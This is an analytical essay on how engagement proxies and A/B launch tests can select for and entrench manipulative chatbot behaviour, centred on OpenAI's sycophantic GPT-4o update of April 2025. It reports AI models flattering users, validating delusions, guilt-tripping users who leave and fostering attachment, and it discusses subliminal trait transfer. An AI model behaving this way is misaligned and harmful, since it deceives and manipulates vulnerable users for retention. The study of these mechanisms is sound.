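Suppose 10% of users would try one podcast and then come back on two more days, while 6% would try another and come back on nine. Multiplying the share who try each podcast by their total days of listening, including the first, gives scores of 0.3 and 0.6, so the second podcast ranks higher even though fewer users would try it. Spotify estimated the number of later days from its records of people who had discovered each show anywhere in the app. This reduced the standard error about 350-fold compared with using total listening, equivalent to having more than 120,000 times as much data.

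In the same live test, among users whose recommendation could differ between the policies, the new method raised 60-day listening to the recommended show by 81%, although fewer people tried the show. In a nine-week test on a whole row of recommendations, the method raised total podcast listening by 1.7% in the eighth week.

Spotify's method depends on having a specific item whose later use can be tracked. If somebody keeps using a general assistant because it once explained a tax form well, their later chats may have nothing to do with taxes. The method would probably transfer more easily to a companion app, where a company could record whether people return to the same character. Training on that record could also reinforce behavior that makes people attached to the characters.

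### Quick measures fitted to slow outcomes

Companies can bring retention into gradient training by predicting it from measurements available sooner. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) defines a surrogate index as the long-term outcome predicted from short-term measurements. A company fits the prediction to old data that include both, then applies it to a new experiment that has only the short-term measurements. If each extra active day in the first week goes with 28-day retention that is 4 percentage points higher, and a candidate model adds 0.1 active days, the index predicts a gain of 0.4 points.

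Athey and colleagues tested the idea on a job-training program in California. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the program's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the nine-year data. An index of short-term measurements can give a more precise estimate than the long-term outcome because it leaves out variation those measurements can't explain, much of which is noise.

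The method requires a fair comparison in the new experiment, such as one based on random assignment. It also requires that the whole long-term effect pass through the short-term measurements, and that those measurements predict the outcome equally well in the old and new data. The last two conditions could easily fail for chatbots. People with more free time chat more both this week and next month, so old data exaggerate how much an extra active day increases later use. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that this kind of confounding can hide a change that raises short-term engagement and lowers retention. And if a chatbot gets an extra active day by making someone feel guilty, resentment may drive them away later without showing up in the first week's numbers.

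A surrogate index can still lead to better decisions than a short-term metric. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a trial at the *Boston Globe*, where researchers used such an index to decide which subscribers should get discounts. The resulting policy did better than existing practice, while a policy that maximized revenue over the first few months showed no detectable improvement.

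The best proxy also depends on the size of the test. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the long-term outcome:

$$\text{quality} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \text{noise}/\text{signal}}}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the true effects on the two metrics. Signal is the variance of the proxy's true effects across experiments, and noise is the variance of its measurement error. The square-root part is the accuracy from the breeder's equation.

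Suppose that in a small test, early retention has a ρ of 1 but 24 times as much noise as signal, while message count has a ρ of 0.6 and equal noise and signal. Early retention then has a quality of 0.20 and message count has 0.42, so the company should use message count to decide. With 100 times as many users, early retention is the better choice, with a quality of 0.90 compared with 0.60 for message count. A small chatbot company may thus have good statistical reasons to select on message count that a large one can ignore. Tripuraneni and colleagues found that on 307 real tests of a recommender system, a mixture of metrics, adjusted to each test's size, had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.26 for the best single metric.

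*Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) extends this to experiment design, recommending that companies run many small tests when their proxy is excellent and fewer, larger ones when it is poor.

Once a company has a proxy for retention, it can score every conversation with that proxy and use the score as a reward. Slingshot's outcome model and Meta's hearts model both work roughly this way. A long-term goal can therefore influence millions of weight updates even though the company observes the goal itself only a few times a year.

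But training also optimizes the proxy harder than a launch test does. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a company that finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60 well, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did before. Participants in their workshop considered a proxy reliable only for changes similar to the ones used to fit it, and training can produce changes that nobody has tried.

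### What a longer horizon rewards

The time period measured also affects which behaviors are rewarded. A flattering reply may please someone today and also make them want more flattery next week. Training that rewards only the immediate reaction to each reply gives no extra reward for increasing that desire, while a 28-day launch test also measures the consequences of the increase.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that adding selection can have this effect even when every learner is short-sighted. In one experiment, a program repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Compared with defecting, cooperating lowered its score by half a point in the current round but raised it by one point in the next. A program that always cooperated therefore averaged zero per round, while one that always defected averaged minus half a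 point. Because training rewarded only the current round, the programs should have learned to defect, and without selection they nearly always did.

The researchers then trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations, the programs now often learned to cooperate, although the training reward had not changed. This happened even when selection took place after every round. A program that was cooperating had probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it was already receiving the benefit when the researchers scored it. A launch test is similar because it scores each candidate on users whom that candidate has been influencing for weeks.

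Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where a small neural network predicted which article a user would click. Showing a user an article increased interest in its topic among users of the same type, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to visit. The network could therefore become more accurate by learning to predict its users or by ending up with more predictable ones. The researchers ran 20 such networks at once and selected the most accurate every ten steps. Accuracy rose faster than without selection, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users shifted sooner.

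The researchers built these influences into the simulation, so it can't show how strong they are among real users. Selection also didn't always make matters worse, since at accuracies below about 60% the selected networks changed their users less than the others did. The simulation selected on accuracy rather than retention, and it did so far more often relative to training than a company with 13 retention tests a year could.

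The researchers tried to remove the incentive by rotating the programs among copies of the environment, so that each program's influence mostly benefited the programs that came after it. This worked well in the simple game but not on the simulated news site.

An A/B test also misses one of the two changes in that simulation, the change in who starts using the chatbot. A candidate can score better by changing the users in its group or by retaining those who are easiest to keep. But the company decides how many people enter each group and draws both groups from the same pool. If a clingy chatbot gradually got a reputation that attracted lonely people and put others off, the new arrivals would be split evenly between the candidates, and neither would gain an advantage in the test.

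## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI trained a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, partly on users' ratings, and launched it partly because users in an A/B test responded well to it. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. This is the best-documented case of user feedback influencing both the training and the launch of a flattering chatbot.

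OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in April 2025 and a longer post-mortem on May 2. The *New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in November. The newspaper and the company agree on the outline but differ on several points that affect who or what is to blame.

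### What OpenAI changed in training

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and more recent data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

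An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point less than an honest one on the primary reward, and each of three changes to training gives the flattering reply a 0.4-point advantage. With one change, the flattering reply still scores 0.6 points less, so training discourages flattery, but with all three it scores 0.2 points more, so training makes flattery more common. Testing the changes one at a time would give little warning of this.

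Hill and Valentino-DeVries give one cause. They report that the teams that examined the update afterward found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI is more cautious, calling its assessment early and saying that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It adds that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. In the invented example, dropping any one of the three changes would have prevented the problem, so blaming only one of them would be somewhat arbitrary.

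The system message may have contributed too. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI, who said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI doesn't list this as a cause in either of its posts. If the message was new at launch, the A/B test had measured a different combination of model and system message from the one everyone received.

Users' approval had probably been shaping GPT-4o before April, so the new reward probably strengthened an existing influence. In its first explanation, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as a regular part of how it teaches its models. The *Wall Street Journal*, in a report that To Vima republished in February 2026, said researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their preferences to train updates to the model.

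### How HH won

Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o for the April update, each trained slightly differently. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI picked "a handful" with the best scores on intelligence and safety, then A/B tested them on some users. The standout was a version staff came to call HH. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

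The closest thing to a public count of the candidate models is "a handful". OpenAI describes testing one model and mentions no other candidates. It reports that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and that its A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

Return visits probably counted in HH's favor, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI by then. But neither account shows that return visits decided the choice. Users also preferred HH, so it might have won even if return visits hadn't been counted. Lambert (2025) estimates in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that OpenAI checks on the order of hundreds of signals before a release.

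Nor do the accounts give the length of the test or the size of HH's lead, which the winner's curse had probably inflated.

The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH in what the company calls a vibe check. A member of the team said that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees told the newspaper that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

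OpenAI's account is milder. The company says that some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off and some worried about its tone and style, but that hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal finding. But if staff were already discussing sycophancy by name, it is harder to say that OpenAI simply missed the problem, because it had a warning and gave other evidence more weight.

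The accounts agree about the decision to launch HH. OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good. None of its launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, although its rival Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back a model with good test results because some experts disliked how it felt. The company says it launched HH because of the positive signals from users.

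### The launch and the return to GG

OpenAI started rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. People complained right away about unearned praise. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe," the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which OpenAI says reduced much of the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

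The complaints don't necessarily contradict the A/B test. The test averaged the reactions of a small group, while the loudest complaints came from users Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's most vocal. Most people could have mildly preferred HH while a minority found it ridiculous. OpenAI also withdrew HH too soon for anyone to learn whether it would have kept more users over a month.

OpenAI replaced HH with a version from late March, known internally as GG. GG was sycophantic too, though the company described it as more balanced. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. They report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in math, science and coding.

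Other warnings came before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was helping to explain the mysteries of the universe. The choice of HH can therefore explain at most why GPT-4o became more sycophantic in late April, not how it first became sycophantic.

### How much selection the choice applied

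If "a handful" means three to eight candidates, picking the best one applied 1.6 to 3 bits of selection. The next table compares three assumptions. The figure of 40 for the original "many" versions is invented.

| Assumption | Bits from users' responses | Bits in total |
|---|---|---|
| One finished update, which OpenAI could launch or reject | at most 1 | at most 1 |
| Best of five in the A/B test | 2.3 | 2.3 |
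| 40 versions, cut to five by offline scores, then the best of five | 2.3 | 5.3 |

The offline cut in the last row adds three bits of selection, but that selection was for intelligence and safety scores. The total also leaves out any earlier decisions about which separate changes to include in the update.

Training used far more information about what users like than the launch decision did, possibly millions of bits from the comparisons that the *Wall Street Journal* described. But the launch decision, which contained two or three bits, determined which model reached a service that 500 million people used each week.

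The earlier example of the breeder's equation used a test accuracy of 0.86 and a correlation of 0.4 between flattery and retention. With those values, choosing the best of five candidates would raise flattery by about 0.4 standard deviations. Even if the test had ranked the candidates by flattery alone, the average increase would be only 1.16 standard deviations. How much this would change actual replies depends on how OpenAI trained the five candidates.

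### Dividing the increase between training and selection

If B is the share of replies that flatter the user, the increase from GG to HH splits into two parts:

$$B_{HH} - B_{GG} = \left(\bar{B} - B_{GG}\right) + \left(B_{HH} - \bar{B}\right)$$

Here B̄ is the average for the candidates in the A/B test. The first bracket is the change that training made to the typical candidate, and the second is what OpenAI added by picking HH instead of a typical candidate. OpenAI doesn't give these rates in either of its accounts, so the figures in the next table are invented. They show how much the answer depends on which candidates OpenAI trained with the new ratings reward.

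| Who got the ratings reward | GG | Average of five candidates | HH | Added by training | Added by the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five candidates | 20% | 40% | 42% | 20 points | 2 points |
| HH alone | 20% | 24% | 40% | 4 points | 16 points |

If all five candidates had the reward, launching any of them would have caused a similar scandal, so the A/B test made little difference. If only HH had it, the test led OpenAI to choose the one candidate it should have rejected. The public accounts are consistent with both possibilities. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the recipes differed only slightly. That perhaps makes a shared reward more likely, but the slight difference could also be a different weight on users' ratings.

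The split between training and selection is partly arbitrary, because HH's flattery reached the public only through both steps. Even when selection accounts for 16 of the 20 points, training first had to produce a model that flattered in 40% of its replies. And a flattering candidate would have done no harm outside the test if OpenAI had rejected it.

The A/B test was unlikely to correct errors in the training because thumbs ratings counted in both. Reusing a reward model to approve a launch has the same problem. Return visits are a different measure, but they wouldn't have revealed the problem either if people come back to a chatbot that praises them.

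According to the employees, the test favored HH over the alternatives, and according to the company, the result outweighed the objections of people who had noticed something wrong. This doesn't show that HH won because of its flattery. It may have differed from the other candidates in other ways that users liked, and one winner can't establish a correlation between flattery and winning.

### What would have happened otherwise

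If OpenAI had trained the same candidates but run no A/B test, the case for launching HH would have been weaker, because the company says it based the launch on users' responses. But the offline evaluations would still have looked good, and no launch evaluation would have measured sycophancy. OpenAI might have kept GG, launched HH anyway, or picked another candidate that flattered users nearly as much. The evidence supports the claim that the A/B result was the deciding factor, but it doesn't establish that users would have received a less sycophantic model without the test.

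Suppose OpenAI had run the same test but left out the ratings reward. The company and the newspaper both give reasons to think the candidates would have flattered users less, so the winner probably would have too. But the winner might still have been sycophantic, because GG was and because OpenAI had other ways of training on user preferences. If flattery brought people back, the test would still have favored the most flattering of these candidates.

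The evidence is clearest about what would have happened in a third case, where OpenAI had the same candidates and test results but let its expert testers block a launch. HH would probably not have been released, because the company says it considered withholding the model over the testers' concerns. It later called the launch the wrong decision and promised to treat such concerns as grounds for blocking a launch.

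It's less clear that a longer test would have helped. OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That would help if people tire of flattery within a few weeks. But according to To Vima, people involved in training GPT-4o said the company credited the model with large jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o was also more capable than its predecessor, and ChatGPT was growing for many reasons, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, the jumps give little reason to expect that a month of data on return visits would have counted against HH.

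### What lawsuits have added

Later legal filings contain more about OpenAI's alleged motives than about how it chose HH. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), which a mother filed after her daughter's suicide in July 2025, alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o to maximize engagement and that the April update made it even more sycophantic.

If the complaint's allegations are accurate, their dates make them stronger evidence about the versions OpenAI kept than about HH, which it withdrew. One of the complaint's examples of the model's changed tone is a reply from April 21 that took the daughter's side in a conflict with her girlfriend's mother. By OpenAI's dates, the rollout began three days later, so unless she was in the A/B test, the reply came from an earlier version, probably GG. The complaint also quotes replies from June, more than a month after the withdrawal,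 in which the chatbot still presented itself as the person who would stay with her.

In October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. The states present sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company worked to manipulate users and make them dependent (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). OpenAI's actions in April 2025 partly support this claim, since the company launched a version that brought people back, over the objections of its own experts. But a company can select a flattering model without intending to flatter users if it selects for a metric that flattery raises.

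Investigators may already have some of the missing evidence. *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on sycophancy and on user engagement and retention. The most useful records for this question would be the training recipe, the A/B results and some measure of flattery for each candidate that lost to HH.

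## Whether selection alone can entrench a behavior

OpenAI withdrew HH but replaced it with GG, which was also sycophantic, and GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026. Launch tests could contribute to such persistence, but only if their effect goes beyond the selection of a single bad version.

The claim that selection shapes user-influencing behavior has three versions. The weakest is that selection can pick such a behavior once, which may have happened with HH. The second is that selection can strengthen the behavior over successive launches, with each winner going a little further than the last. The strongest is that selection can entrench the behavior, meaning that it persists across later versions because the launch process penalizes removing it.

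The argument for entrenchment has four premises:

1. The candidates for a launch differ in how much they show the behavior.
2. The behavior raises the metric that decides the launch.
3. Later candidates inherit the behavior from the winner.
4. A successor without the behavior scores lower on the metric, so it fails the launch test.

The first premise is usually safe to assume for common behaviors such as flattery. The second has some support, since people say they would return to a chatbot that agrees with them, but no public study has measured how flattery affects retention over a month. The third depends on how engineers build the next model, and the fourth depends on the company's rule for accepting it.

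### Six launches with and without inheritance

In the earlier example of a company that chose the best of eight candidates by retention, the average candidate made users feel guilty in 20% of goodbyes and the winner did so in about 25%. Suppose the company repeats this choice six times. Let c be the share of the winner's excess guilt that the next set of candidates inherits on average, and let D be the winner's excess over the original 20%, in percentage points. Then

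$$D_t = c\,D_{t-1} + 4.9$$

If c is less than 1, D levels off at 4.9/(1 − c). The table shows how often the winner uses guilt.

| Share inherited (c) | Launch 1 | Launch 2 | Launch 3 | Launch 6 | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 27% | 29% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 25% | 29% | 33% | 43% | 69% |
| 1 | 25% | 30% | 35% | 49% | keeps rising |

Without inheritance, selection can keep guilt slightly above the level that training produces, but the increases can't accumulate from one launch to the next. If the company stopped using retention after the sixth launch, guilt would return to 20% at the next one. If each launch inherited half of the previous launch's excess, guilt would take about three launches to fall to 21%.

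With full inheritance, guilt would stay at 49% even after tests stopped favoring it. Engineers who noticed the behavior could still train it away without failing any test, so it wouldn't be entrenched.

These are averages, and chance moves the winner's rate by nearly 10 points at each launch. With full inheritance, these chance changes also accumulate, reaching a standard deviation of about 24 points over six launches. A behavior that has become more common over several versions may therefore have done so by chance, even if the metric didn't favor it.

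### What successors inherit

New candidates inherit the most behavior when engineers continue training from the winning checkpoint. They start with all of its behaviors and lose only those that further training changes.

The winner's conversations can also pass on its habits, even to a model with entirely new weights. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied what happens when developers keep retraining a model on a dataset that includes its own earlier outputs. In each round, people add m new examples and the current model adds k. Suppose that training never produces a model whose bias differs from that of its training data by more than δ. Taori and Hashimoto proved that the model's bias then stays within

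$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

of the bias in the original human data, however many rounds there are. If the model writes four of every five new examples, the limit is 5δ. This is the same arithmetic as in the launch example, with c equal to the model's share of the new data. When people add nothing, the formula gives no limit.

The size of δ depends on how the model chooses its outputs. Suppose two-thirds of a set of indistinguishable photos are labeled "nurse" and one-third "doctor." A model that labels two-thirds of new photos "nurse" preserves the mix, but one that always picks the likelier label calls everyone a nurse, which skews the next dataset further toward nurses. In an experiment on text generation, toxicity and repetition grew over the rounds, but models that sampled words at random from the predicted probabilities were much more stable than models that searched for the likeliest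 text.

Chatbots usually sample their words, so reusing a random set of their conversations might do little harm. But companies often reuse the replies that users or reward models preferred, which pushes the data in the same direction every round. The theorem also assumes that the inputs stay the same, but people who come to see a chatbot as a confidant will have different conversations with it.

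OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a harmless case of this kind of inheritance. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for its "Nerdy" personality option. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy option produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin".

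During training, the habit also spread to answers written without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI then found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. It describes a loop in which models learn from text that earlier models wrote. GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never launched with the Nerdy option.

Gradient training created this habit, and reused data helped spread it. There is no sign that launch tests favored goblins, so the case supports the third premise but not the fourth. A company can interrupt this process, as OpenAI did by removing the reward and filtering the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so for that model it added an instruction to its coding tool's prompt. Flattery would be harder to filter, because no short list of words identifies it.

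A behavior can also persist because developers reuse the training method that produced it. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on user signals barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected when people compared replies on Chatbot Arena (reposted by Low, 2025, as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*). The model's success led engineers to keep using those signals for later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. Success can therefore entrench a training method, and a new model trained the same way may develop the same behavior even if it inherits no weights or conversations.

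### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. If the teacher flatters people in those outputs, the student can learn to flatter by ordinary imitation, whatever base model it started from. Research on subliminal learning suggests that filtering out the flattering replies may not always prevent this.

Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A developer tells a teacher model that it loves cats and asks it to continue sequences of random numbers. The developer discards any output containing anything but numbers, then fine-tunes a student model on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student says "cat" more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

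Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the teacher and student starting from the same weights. When they do, a small training step toward the teacher's outputs, on any subject, also tends to move the student's weights toward the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights, which would limit hidden inheritance to successors built on the same base model.

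Later experiments give conflicting results on how strict that condition is. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, concluded that preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not transfer between the Qwen and OLMo model families in either direction. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer even between models that differed in starting weights, training data or architecture, though not in every pair they tested.

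With number sequences, 97% of small Pythia students that shared a base model with their teacher showed a stronger preference than any comparison student, and the median increase among those students was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, only 19% did, and the median increase was 0.8 points. Sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage when the student wrote its own text and learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each next word.

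Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. In their experiments, it depended on the settings of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a student model that kept its training prompt named wolves in about 50% of its answers, compared with 13% when the researchers removed the prompt and 9% before training. But Tang and colleagues got transfer in a small model while training all its weights, so the disagreement isn't settled.

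These experiments mostly concern favorite animals, and a tendency to flatter might spread more easily or less easily than those preferences. Flattery that is visible in the training data probably matters more for entrenchment than hidden transmission, because a company that trains a new model on its chatbot's conversations without removing the flattery can pass it on directly.

### How a retention rule becomes a ratchet

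Many companies would consider it sensible to require that each new version of a chatbot retain users at least as well as the current one. Under this rule, each launch that increases retention raises the standard for the next. If part of an increase came from making users feel guilty, a later version that stops doing so must make up the lost retention some other way, which makes the behavior harder to remove.

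Suppose the six launches with full inheritance have raised the use of guilt to 49% of goodbyes, and engineers build a successor that returns to 20%. In the earlier example, a chatbot that always used guilt kept 2 percentage points more users than one that never did. The 29-point drop would therefore lower retention by about 0.59 points. If each version's retention is measured with a standard error of 0.3 points, the difference between them has a standard error of 0.42.

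The next table shows how often three possible rules would block the successor. In the last column, the successor has other improvements that exactly cancel the loss.

| The company blocks the successor if | Nothing else changes | Other improvements cancel the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Retention is significantly lower | 28% | 2.5% |
| Measured retention is lower at all | 92% | 50% |
| The test can't rule out a loss of more than 0.5 points | 99% | 78% |

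Whether the successor is approved depends heavily on how the rule is worded. A company that blocks only significant losses in retention would usually approve it, while one that requires proof that the successor won't harm retention would nearly always reject it.

The ratchet is also weaker than the second column suggests. In the example, each launch gained about 0.5 points of retention from advantages unrelated to guilt, so the ordinary gain from one launch would nearly offset the retention lost by removing all the guilt that six launches had added. Engineers could also remove the guilt gradually. Cutting it by 5 points lowers retention by 0.1 points, and the first rule would block such a cut only about 4% of the time.

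The successor is less likely to be selected if it competes with candidates that have the same improvements and still use guilt. Against seven of those, it would win about one time in 50, compared with one in eight if guilt had no effect. Guilt can then persist without anyone forbidding its removal, because the company keeps finding a candidate with better retention, and someone has to argue for giving that up.

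Removing a behavior may also lose more engagement than adding it gained. By the time a company tries to remove it, some users who disliked it have left, and some who stayed have come to rely on it. A test on existing users then measures their reaction to losing something familiar, which could be stronger than their original reaction to getting it.

A behavior that does nothing for retention can still persist if it comes with something the company values. For example, OpenAI kept GG for its technical gains. Better training could separate the behavior from the gains, but that takes time, and a rollback can only restore a version that already exists.

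### GPT-4o's replacement and return

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe GPT-5 as validating users less and pushing back more against delusional thinking.

There is no public account of how GPT-5 affected retention in pre-launch tests, so it's not known whether OpenAI expected retention to fall or rise. Either way, its launch process let a less flattering successor become the default, which counts against a strong form of the fourth premise.

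The resistance came from users, many of whom protested after the launch under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, and Sam Altman wrote that the company would "watch usage to determine how long to support it" (Willison, 2025). Altman later told reporters that only "a very small percentage" of people were in parasocial relationships (one-sided attachments to characters or celebrities), according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*. But he also said attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology, as Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports.

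The protesters had several motives. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and 13% described depending on it for work. Many people also objected to losing the choice of model, and Lai found that the more explicitly posts described this loss, the more often they framed the protest as a matter of users' rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of how common these feelings were among ChatGPT's users.

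When GPT-4o returned, people had to pay for it and select it. From September, OpenAI could also switch sensitive or emotional conversations to another model partway through, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The restrictions must have lowered that figure.

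The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* notes that 0.1% of users could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. Such a small share of users can protest loudly enough to bring a model back while barely affecting the average that decides a launch. If they had all quit, retention would have fallen by at most about 0.1 percentage points, and detecting a drop that small takes roughly four million users per test group.

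User attachment is a different mechanism from inheritance. When a successor inherits a behavior through its weights or training data, the behavior continues even if no user wants it. Attachment keeps an old model available because people ask for it, whether or not its successor shares its habits. Users can even turn against a successor that does share them. Lai quotes a student who told Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend."

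*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of psychological safety across GPT models, relays one researcher's warning that a model optimized for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. Users may then stay attached to the model even after the company decides to retire it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were building their own versions of GPT-4o before its retirement date.

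Users' attachment to a model can still affect later models if the company responds to it. OpenAI said that feedback from people who wanted GPT-4o back "directly shaped GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2," including their personality and the controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Some of what people missed in GPT-4o returned because employees decided to put it back, so a behavior can reappear in a successor that didn't inherit it. That isn't necessarily harmful, since a chatbot can be warm without flattering people or encouraging delusions.

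### The push for daily users in late 2025

In October 2025, two months after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he said OpenAI was facing the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

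In December, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals." Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, write that such signals, including one-click feedback, had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic and had also raised daily use considerably. Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects, and OpenAI said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence.

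This is the closest thing in the public record to the retention ratchet. OpenAI launched a safer model, then its leaders treated the model's weaker appeal as a problem to fix. The pressure came from company-wide goals and competition with Google rather than from a failed A/B test, and Altman proposed more training on user signals as the remedy. Selection may have helped decide which updates met the goal, but that isn't in the reports.

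An increase in daily users does not show that flattery came back, since it could come from a faster chatbot or better images, which were also on OpenAI's list for its next releases. The episode is better evidence that the demand for engagement persists than that any particular behavior persists.

### What could break the chain

New base models are the most serious obstacle to entrenchment. When a company trains a new model from scratch, it discards the old weights, and it can also replace the old rewards. In the six-launch example, a complete reset after every third launch would keep guilt from rising above 35%, even with full inheritance in between. But the reset has to include the data and the methods. A company that trains new weights on its old chatbot's best-rated conversations carries over much of the behavior it meant to discard.

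A behavior may also eventually drive users away, in which case candidates without it will do better in a long enough test, and the same selection rule that preserved the behavior will help remove it. This could well be true of making users feel guilty for leaving, since pleading made people more inclined to quit an imagined app. But if people start to leave only after six months, candidates without the behavior will still do worse in a 28-day test, and the company will see a slow decline that none of its launch tests explains.

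Companies also respond to scandals and lawsuits, sometimes faster than a metric would prompt them to, as OpenAI did when it withdrew HH. When the company retired GPT-4o, a California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits involving users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone. The Decoder, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI officials had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move people to safer alternatives. This is strong evidence that a company can abandon a popular model despite its users' attachment. It is weaker evidence that companies will remove subtle behaviors, such as a chatbot hinting that it has one more thing to say, which are unlikely to prompt lawsuits and may never cause a scandal.

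Finally, ChatGPT's models now change quickly, even if six launches may seem too few to entrench a behavior. OpenAI released GPT-5 and five numbered successors between August 2025 and April 2026. It retired GPT-5.1 on March 11, about four months after launch, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. It also made smaller updates. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list one to the style of GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026, and say that the tone of GPT-5.3 Instant directly reflected user feedback.

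At that pace, the number of launches matters less than how much of each winner's excess guilt its successors inherit. If they inherit half, the rate of guilt is close to its ceiling after three launches. If they inherit all of it, six launches can more than double the original rate, but only because the candidates in the example differ so much. If the spread among candidates were one percentage point instead of ten, and the correlation with retention were just as strong, the same six launches would raise the rate from 20% to about 23%.

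## Using launch tests to select against user influence

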